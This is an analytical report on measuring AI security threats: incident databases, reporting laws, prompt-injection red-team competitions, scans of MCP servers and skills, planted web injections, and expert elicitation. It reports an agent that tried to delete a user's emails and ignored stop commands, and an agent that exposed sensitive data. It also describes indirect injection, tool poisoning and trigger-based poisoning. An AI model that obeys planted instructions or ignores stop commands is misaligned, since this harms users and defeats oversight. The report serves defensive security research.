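| AI Act risk level | Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B did worse than chance |

Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did best overall. MIT then had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions on the AI Act. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every classification. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94 percent of the time on average, compared with 69 percent for Haiku 4.5.

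MIT concludes that the models' accuracy is comparable to the human baseline, but the comparison favors the models because MIT measured the reviewers against each other and the models against the labels the reviewers settled on. Suppose two reviewers agree on six of ten incidents, and the final labels follow each reviewer on two of the other four. Each reviewer then matches the final labels on eight incidents. A model that matches seven would beat the baseline of six but still do worse than either reviewer.

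Ten incidents is also a very small sample, as MIT acknowledges, and MIT tested the revised instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to revise them. It plans a larger study with separate incidents held back for checking. For a threat ranking, the low agreement on severity is the most worrying result, because incident counts don't measure loss and the ranking would have to estimate it from severity ratings.

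### Harm that never reaches the press

Public databases include only incidents that someone has published an account of. Of the 19 entries on formal records, at least nine concern court filings or rulings, most with false citations or quotations. Such errors often become public because courts keep public files, opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations, and judges explain in writing why they impose sanctions. An invented figure in a company's internal memo may do just as much damage, but no one outside the company is likely to learn of it.

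Language also affects which incidents get recorded. The Kosovo entries include events that had received little or no attention from foreign media. Six of them date from 2025 and went unrecorded for months until Atherton looked. There is no reason to think Kosovo is exceptional, so a similar search in other small countries would probably find many more cases, though nobody knows which categories would grow the most.

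Confidential breaches are the largest gap for a security list. A company that discovers a prompt injection in its own support bot can fix it quietly, and no public database can include the incident unless the law requires a notice or someone leaks the story. Deepfakes of politicians are public from the start, so misinformation would look more common than prompt injection even if the two happened equally often. MITRE's scheme could help correct for this, but outsiders can't count reports that only its members see.

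Entries also arrive late. More than 40 of the 148 entries added from May through July 2026 concern events from before 2026, and one dates from 2020. A sudden rise in a category can therefore mean that editors have been adding old cases.

### Rising counts and falling rates

The AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index that the website Globaia quotes. More people were using AI, and they were using it for more things, so the count would have risen even if each use had become safer. Here is how that could happen, with invented numbers:

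| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 800 million |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 360 |
| Recorded incidents per million users | 1.0 | 0.45 |

The count more than triples while the rate falls by 55 percent. But the accuracy of the rate depends on how completely editors record incidents. If they caught 10 percent of real incidents in year 1 and only 4 percent in year 3, because they couldn't keep up, the true numbers were 1,000 and 9,000, and the true rate rose from 10 to about 11 per million.

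Using rates instead of counts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that in year 3, 300 of the recorded incidents involved the 750 million people who used only chatbots, and 60 involved the 50 million who used agents. Chatbots had more incidents, but agents had a higher rate, at 1.2 incidents per million users against 0.4. The count is the better guide to total harm at present, because expected harm depends partly on how many people are exposed. A company deciding whether to give its chatbot the powers of an agent should care more about the rate.

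Aviation has the data to measure harm relative to use. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970. There is no comparable public measure of AI use. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news, but that proportion would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

The number of software flaws recorded also rises when people search harder, and more searching with AI could change which kinds are found. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the vulnerabilities found by AI let an attacker run code remotely.

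### Eight incidents in OWASP's round-up

OWASP also publishes short selections of AI security incidents. The one for January 1 to April 11, 2026 has eight cases, listed by the news site Claw Times. Only one case in that list has a CVE number, CVE-2025-59528. Attackers were exploiting this flaw in Flowise, a tool for building LLM applications, to run their own code.

Some AI incidents would have no CVE record because they can happen without the kind of flaw those records describe. For example, an agent built on OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and ignored commands to stop. In another case, an internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorized to see it. A ranking made only from CVE records would miss both. The AI Incident Database has entries for both events, which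 took place in February and March, but they weren't added until May or later.

GrafanaGhost, another of the eight, would probably fail the AI Incident Database's test. It was a way to steal data through prompt injection in the AI features of Grafana, a monitoring tool. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, it would count as a hazard, not an incident, unless someone used it to do harm. So no single source is likely to hold all eight.

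OWASP linked each case to entries on its lists, and those choices are debatable too. In one case, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help break into Mexican government agencies and exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. OWASP filed this under excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure, among other entries. But the attackers were using the model as their own tool, which seems closer to the weaponized abuse that OWASP kept off its 2026 list.

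The OWASP GenAI Security Project says its round-up isn't meant to be exhaustive, and the number of cases shouldn't be read as a trend. It chose six cases for the next quarter, but that doesn't mean attacks became rarer.

### What companies now have to report

Mandatory reporting could fill the gap left by confidential breaches. Three recent laws require it, but each covers a narrow part of the problem.

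The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has the most to do with security. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn their national response team when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products, and 72 hours to send a fuller report, as Constantin explains. The reports go through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover. However, the law governs products, not how companies deploy agents. If a business gives an agent too many permissions and the agent deletes its customer records, the software's maker may have nothing to report.

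The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act has a similar requirement for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for many of these systems until as late as December 2027.

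California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A chatbot that leaks a customer's address after a prompt injection falls far below that threshold. The company might have to report the leak under ordinary data protection law, but it wouldn't have to name prompt injection as the cause.

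Little of this information will be public. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, though the state must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. The AI Act doesn't require a public register of serious incidents. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, ENISA can add a reported flaw to the European vulnerability database if the flaw is publicly known, a fix is available, and the manufacturer agrees.

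Of the eight cases in OWASP's round-up, the attacks on Flowise fit the Cyber Resilience Act best, and they are the one case that already had a CVE number. The new reports should give authorities better evidence of which software flaws attackers use, but they will add much less on excessive agency or misinformation, where the public record is weakest. Regulators wouldn't need to name companies to support a threat ranking. A yearly count by type of attack, with the number of companies that reported, would already be more useful than most of what is public now.

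## How often AI systems fail when tested

Prevalence data come from testing systems directly for a weakness, so they don't depend on someone noticing a failure and making it public, as incident databases do. For AI systems, the closest equivalents to OWASP's incidence rate come from public competitions to break AI agents, scans of components that anyone can reach over the internet, and penetration tests, in which a company pays outsiders to attack its software.

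### A competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several AI developers. In it, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents built on 13 models. The competition covered indirect prompt injection, where the malicious text comes from something the agent reads, such as an email or a code file, rather than from the user. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary job, and the attacker had one place to insert text and one harmful action to make the agent take. In nearly all scenarios, the attack counted as a success only if the agent's reply to the user also showed no sign of it. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

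Attackers made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 of them (3.2 percent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant pace, so attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas by the end.

The concealment rule lowers these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the conditions for the reply. About a quarter did for Opus 4.5, so it probably took the harmful action in about 2 percent of attempts. The higher figures are more useful to a company that mainly wants to know whether an agent will send its money to a stranger.

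In other ways the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon helped design the scenarios, and their involvement could have favored their models, though one of Amazon's models was among the easiest to break in a later test.

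An earlier Gray Swan competition, in 2025, produced a similar rate. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports more than 2 million attempts and 60,000 violations, or about 3 percent, and again every agent failed. The similarity is probably a coincidence because, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the earlier competition also covered malicious code, misinformation and violent content, and the attacker could be the user.

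### One attempt or a hundred

A failure rate of 3 percent sounds low, but an attacker can usually try again. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate per attempt)^(number of attempts)

If each attack has a 3 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. A vendor could truthfully say that its model resists 97 percent of attacks, even though a persistent attacker would probably succeed.

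Tests of three models show that real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for one model, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for two newer ones.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
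| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The formula predicts too many failures, most likely because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose that 60 of 100 targets fail on 5 percent of attempts and the other 40 never fail. The average rate per attempt is 3 percent, but after 100 attempts on each target, about 60 will have failed instead of the 95 the formula predicts. A buyer therefore needs both the rate per attempt and the share of targets that eventually fail. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate per attempt was 17 times that of Opus 4.5. But attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios, which is less than three times the 13 in which they succeeded against Opus.

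Failure rates also depend on which attacks are used. Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5 percent of competition attempts, which included unsuccessful attacks by beginners. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, it failed in 2.5 percent. The 4.7 percent in the table comes from attacks that The Decoder describes as "very strong". The rerun also changed how the models ranked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest in the competition, failed 45 percent of the time in the rerun, while Qwen3 VL failed 53 percent and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier 51 percent.

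How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8 percent of first attempts succeeded, and the figure reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1 percent by the 200th attempt.

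Even with the same attacks and setting, the measured success rate depends on what counts as a success. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, 19.6 percent of attacks counted as successful when scored by a language model, compared with 15.4 percent when scored by a fixed set of rules.

These choices can reverse a ranking. Luna was the most robust of the three versions of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, where average failure rates were 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). It was the least robust in the test that Schneier on Security cites, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0 percent of the time against Sol, 30.4 percent against Terra and 43.9 percent against Luna.

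These figures also date quickly. By July 2026, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is an improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3 percent of all such situations. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions partly because human attackers adapt to new defenses, which a fixed set of attacks can't do.

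### Scans of servers and skills

Competitions test models under controlled conditions, while scans examine systems people have put online. Most of the recent scans cover MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices. Of these, 40.55 percent let anyone use their tools without logging in. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found authentication weaknesses in 91.8 percent.

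Much of the gap comes from different definitions. Padilla counted every server that didn't use OAuth, a standard system for granting access. Another 29 percent of Zhou's servers relied on a fixed key or token, and counting them would raise Zhou's rate to about 70 percent. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from how the servers were selected. Padilla couldn't fully test servers that refused the first connection, and those servers are likely to be better protected than the others.

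Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. They had started with 2,428 such servers but could test only those that let new software register automatically, and they had to drop 316 because of strict corporate access controls. The tests therefore confirm flaws in only about 5 percent of the whole group, though the true share is probably far higher.

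Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 41.6 percent were gone three days later. A scan therefore describes a particular week, and many of the servers it counts may be experiments that nobody depends on.

Padilla's results can also be read as a ranking, since the same tool checked each server for many kinds of weakness.

| Finding | Servers affected | Share of 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication weaknesses | 380 | 91.8% |
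| Accepting malformed messages | 52 | 12.6% |
| Tool poisoning | 47 | 11.4% |
| Command injection | 38 | 9.2% |
| Prompt injection | 22 | 5.3% |
| Supply chain indicators | 14 | 3.4% |

Prompt injection ranked eighth among Padilla's ten findings, four of which are left out here. Padilla counted tool poisoning separately, but it means putting malicious instructions in the names or descriptions of tools that a model reads, which fits OWASP's definition of prompt injection well. Together, the two would cover between 47 and 69 servers, depending on the overlap, and rank second or third. Padilla also excluded attacks through documents that an agent reads, the main subject of Gray Swan's competition. The counts are rough because nobody has measured how often the tool that produced them raises false alarms. Padilla, working alone, confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand.

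Other scans cover agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. *Context Matters* (2026) compares two of these scans. One found a vulnerability in 26.1 percent of 31,132 skills. The other found a critical flaw in 13.4 percent of 3,984 skills and lesser problems in 36.8 percent. The scans covered different marketplaces and used different definitions, so the figures don't show which marketplace is safer.

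The larger scan, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), rated 5.2 percent of skills as having a high-severity problem. It excluded 7,353 skills whose files had been deleted, and it says malicious skills are more likely than others to disappear. If one in five of the deleted skills had a high-severity problem, the overall rate would be about 8 percent.

### Penetration tests of paying customers

A penetration tester can examine a company's private applications, which scans can't reach. The American company Cobalt pools the results of the tests it sells. Cobalt benefits if AI systems look dangerous, and it only samples companies that chose to pay for a test.

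Cobalt's results differ on which finding is most common. In *The LLM Security Blind Spot*, SQL injection was the most common finding in LLM applications, at nearly 20 percent of all issues, ahead of insecure output handling at 14.5 percent and prompt injection at 11.5 percent. In *The AI Pentesting Pulse*, based on 2026 data, prompt injection ranks first, with a frequency of 37.6 percent.

If both figures are shares of all findings, prompt injection's share more than tripled, but the number of applications with the weakness may not have grown. Suppose testers report 12 prompt injection flaws and 88 others in one year. If developers then fix half of the others, prompt injection rises from 12 to 21 percent of findings, even though no more applications have it. Counting affected applications, as OWASP does for its web list, would avoid this problem. Testers may also have started to look for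 prompt injection more carefully, or customers may have submitted more agents and fewer simple chatbots. Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report* used tests from 2022 to 2025, a period that began before most companies had an LLM application.

Cobalt also rated 32 percent of its findings in AI systems as high risk, compared with 12 percent across all its tests (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*). The data come from 2,700 organizations, but that total covers every kind of test, so it is not a sample of AI users. A high rating is a tester's judgment of what could happen and does not measure actual losses.

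### Instructions planted on web pages

Tests show whether an attack would work, but not how often people try it. Anyone can partly measure this by searching the public web for text written to give instructions to AI systems that read it.

Google reported on its security blog in 2026 that it had searched web pages for prompt injections, which are instructions placed in content for AI systems to follow. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google first looked for typical phrases, then had its Gemini model classify the purpose of each match, and then had people check the results. Most of the early matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. Many of the real instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and Google thought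 these were crude.

The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the starting number, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the archive. A monthly copy of 3 billion pages would contain 50 percent more malicious instructions than one of 2 billion, even if such instructions were equally common in both.

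In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages from October 2025 for 3,963 known phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. These pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million sites, so a few sites with many such pages would affect a count of sites much less than a count of pages.

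Two further sources brought the collection to 15,387 instructions. Thousands were defensive, such as orders not to copy personal information, and most of the offensive ones tried to make an AI system produce nonsense. Only 13 tried to extract data. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same wording on several sites and suspected organized tooling.

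The planted instructions also seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models in four formats, asking for a summary of the page each time. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. Small models that received plain text obeyed most often, in 8 percent of trials. At the overall rate of 1.6 percent, and with planted instructions on eight pages in a million, models would obey about one instruction for every 8 million pages they read.

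That figure is only a rough guide to the risk from ordinary browsing. A model that only summarizes a page can do little damage, but an agent with access to email or payments could do a lot after one successful attack. The search could also detect only wording that the researchers already knew, and it missed most pages behind a login. An attacker targeting a particular company would be more likely to send it an email or a document than to wait for its agent to visit a website.

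### Threats without a test

Rates like these exist for only some of the threats on OWASP's list. Padilla skipped tests for denial of service, the closest match to OWASP's "unbounded consumption", because flooding live servers would have disrupted them. Data poisoning is hard to test from outside because a poisoned model may behave normally until it receives a trigger that the tester doesn't know. A ranking by test results would leave such threats out or put them last, regardless of how common they are.

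Tests for misinformation measure something narrower than OWASP's entry. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including those where the model declined to answer. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 2, its hallucination rate is 80 percent by this definition, although it gave a false answer to only 8 percent of the questions. Neither figure shows whether anyone would have acted on the false answers, and neither covers deepfakes.

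Test results also don't measure losses. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers that required no login, most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one belonged to a company and exposed more than 5,000 customer records. The 40.55 percent figure gives all of these servers equal weight.

### Where prompt injection would rank

Prompt injection belongs near the top of a ranking based on prevalence alone. Attackers succeeded against all 13 models in the competition, and an application that lets one of those models read outside text is vulnerable too unless another part of the application blocks the attack. The competition tested no other threats, so its results can't show that prompt injection ranks above them. Prompt injection ranks first in Cobalt's latest data and eighth in Padilla's scan, but the scan left out the most relevant kind of attack.

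It is less clear whether this helps explain the low incident count. OWASP attributes the low count to teams defending well against prompt injection. The tests support that explanation for the best recent models, since Opus 5 withstood 99.8 percent of single attempts, but not for the models many companies were using when the incidents behind the 2026 list occurred. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in every scenario, and Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13 models, failed in about a third. However, companies may have had good safeguards around these models, and the competition didn't measure those.

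Some indirect evidence supports the rival explanation, that public databases have no good place for prompt injection. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found only 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue by February 2026. Zhou and colleagues found 325 flaws in 119 servers, and reporting them produced nine CVE numbers. The catalogue therefore misses many flaws in this area, but most of the 325 concerned logins, so they don't show that it misses prompt injection in particular. In the survey behind Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, a fifth of organizations reported an incident, and according to Lagonsin another 18 percent were unsure. Few of those incidents can have reached a public database, but they include LLM incidents of every kind, not just prompt injection.

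The web searches suggest that few people may have seriously tried to steal data through prompt injection. If only 13 of 15,387 planted instructions sought data, successful thefts would be rare even if defenses were weak and every theft was recorded. The low count would then be poor evidence of how much damage prompt injection could do once attackers take more interest. Google expects their interest to grow because agents are becoming more valuable targets and AI is making attacks cheaper to run.

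## Structured methods for asking experts

Some threats to AI systems have no usable test and hardly any recorded incidents, and for most threats nobody has measured the losses. Anyone ranking the threats has to fill these gaps with expert judgment, and the experts' answers depend heavily on how the questions are asked.

In the 2026 OWASP vote, practitioners scored each threat for importance. No later event could prove a score of 8 wrong, because the score doesn't stand for anything observable. In an elicitation, experts estimate a quantity that somebody could in principle check, such as how many companies will lose customer data through prompt injection next year, and state how uncertain they are. A structured elicitation adds rules on who sees whose answers, when experts may revise them and how the organizers combine them.

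### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, experts answer in two or more rounds without learning who gave which answer. Each expert first answers alone, usually with a short explanation. The organizers then send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons given, and the experts may revise. Anonymity keeps a famous expert from swaying the group by reputation, and the written reasons show when two people have read a question differently. But some experts may move toward the middle just because others are there, so agreement in the last round doesn't prove that the answer is right.

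The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a variant in which the experts talk to each other. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Experts study the question and make a private first estimate, discuss their reasoning, and then make a private second estimate. The organizers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. Experts give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, which helps to reduce overconfidence, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*.

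IDEA also works for choosing items for a list. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants submitted candidate issues, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again. OWASP could run its vote in much the same way.

### Cooke's classical model

Unlike these two methods, Roger Cooke's classical model checks how well each expert estimates. It adds test questions from the experts' field whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. In one elicitation on food-borne illness, a test question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). For each question, an expert gives a median and a 90 percent range, with a 5 percent chance that the true value lies below the range and a 5 percent chance that it lies above.

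With ten test questions, a well-calibrated expert should therefore have about 0.5 true values below the range, 4.5 between its lower end and the median, 4.5 between the median and its upper end, and 0.5 above. The model measures how far the results depart from this:

misfit = 2 × number of questions × sum of [observed share × ln(observed share ÷ expected share)]

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a misfit at least as large as the expert's. A second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. The model multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight and drops experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

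In this invented example, three experts answer ten test questions and then estimate the chance that each of two threats will cause a major loss next year. The cutoff is 0.05.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
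| Weight | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Chance of loss from prompt injection | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of loss from a data leak | 35% | 40% | 45% |

Expert B's misfit is 6.2, and a perfectly calibrated expert would score at least that high about 10 percent of the time. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges and might have sounded the most authoritative in a meeting, but six of the ten true values fell outside those ranges.

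With equal weights, the panel puts prompt injection at 50 percent and the data leak at 40 percent. With performance weights, prompt injection falls to 0.77 × 20 + 0.23 × 50 = 27 percent and the data leak to 36 percent, so the data leak now ranks higher.

### Whether the weights improve predictions

The usual check on performance weights is to set them using some of the test questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies, using 80 percent of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the check to 49 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42.

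"Winning" here means a higher product of calibration and informativeness. Performance weights did better because their ranges were narrower; their average calibration was slightly worse than that of equal weights (0.43 against 0.54).

About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies were so poorly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject their probabilities. To test whether luck alone explained the differences between experts, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If it did, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95 percent of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

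For a single best estimate, most of the benefit of performance weighting may be available without test questions. The simplest method, averaging the experts' medians, produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as those from performance weighting. Performance weighting therefore cut the error by about 39 percent, not the 65 percent that Cooke and colleagues report. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights, which needs no test questions, cut it by about 32 percent. The comparison also seems to have tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which would overstate the benefit of performance weighting.

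Earlier checks gave mixed results. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads, another gives it 20 percent, and it has landed on each side equally often. The experts get equal weight, and the combined chance of tails is 50 percent. If the analyst sets aside one tail as the result to predict, the remaining record favors the first expert four to one, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32 percent.

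That is a good reason to distrust the one-at-a-time results. But Cooke invented the method, and even the better checks measure performance only on other test questions, because the true answers to the questions that prompted a study rarely become known. Performance weighting can also do worse than equal weighting, as it did in one study, on San Diego, no matter how the analysts split the questions.

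Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* calls the method "fairly demanding". It needs an analyst who understands the statistics, and finding good test questions requires deep knowledge of the field. In security, organizers could ask how many flaws CISA will add to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities next quarter, or what share of attacks will succeed in a competition whose results aren't out yet. Good answers would show that an expert can estimate frequencies, but they would be much weaker evidence that the same person can estimate the losses from a poisoned agent memory.

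### How 272 experts ranked AI risks

The largest recent elicitation on AI risk is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Between rounds, the experts saw anonymous comments and charts of the panel's answers.

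These five risks had the highest average severity if governments and companies take no additional measures:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
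| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The first- and fifth-ranked risks differ by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so the top five are better read as one tier than as a strict order. The intervals show the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts differed much more. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical precedent, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals. Some experts thought such a system could quickly cause a catastrophe, while others thought current AI has no goals of its own.

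The main text gives no figure for how much the answers converged between rounds. The survey filled in each expert's previous answers at the start of a new round, which saved time but may have discouraged people from changing them.

The ranking also depended on the question. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent. Overreliance on AI came eighth but ranked 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick the risks that come most easily to mind, or care about something the severity scale leaves out. A top-ten ballot that asks people to choose threats has the same problem.

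Experts also rated each risk assuming that governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 17 to 7 percent, while five other risks remained above 10 percent, including environmental harm at 12 percent. These ratings are more useful for setting budgets because they help estimate how much harm action would prevent. But the researchers didn't specify the measures, so each expert could imagine different ones.

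The probabilities deserve caution. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and 79 percent were from Europe or North America. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions do. The catastrophe threshold also covers both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths, although the loss is far more likely.

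The Delphi panel put false information in its top five, whereas the OWASP voters ranked misinformation 13th of 20. The OWASP voters were judging threats to LLM applications and the Delphi panel was judging harm to the world, so the difference doesn't show that the OWASP voters were wrong.

### Estimating how much AI helps attackers

The non-profit SaferAI has used IDEA to estimate the risk of cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot, in which security experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help. The researchers told them that the chance without AI was 25 percent. The experts then considered five increasingly hard hacking exercises, assuming in turn that each was the hardest the model could solve.

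The experts worked in two separate groups. These are the ranges of their estimates for the first four exercises:

| Exercise | Group A before discussion | Group A after | Group B before discussion | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 27–35% | 28–29% | 25–75% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 35–55% | 35–45% | 25–30% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 30–50% | 32–45% | 30% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 40–60% | 55–60% | 32–35% | 33% |

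Discussion nearly always narrowed the range of estimates within a group, but it didn't bring the two groups' estimates closer together. On the fourth exercise, the gap between their averages grew from 18 to 25 points. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought that isolated exercises reveal little about the messy work of building real malware. If the organizers had run only one group, they could have mistaken its agreement for evidence that its estimates were accurate. Each group had only two to four people, so the figures can only illustrate this risk.

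In a larger study that followed, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine experts estimated how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They gave separate figures for the number of attackers, the attacks each would attempt in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per successful attack. Multiplying these figures gives the expected harm. Because the figures are separate, readers can also see which factor worries an expert, which an importance score does not show.

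The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while a damage estimate has no upper limit. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure the researchers had supplied for attacks without AI, which suggests that the expert had overlooked that figure.

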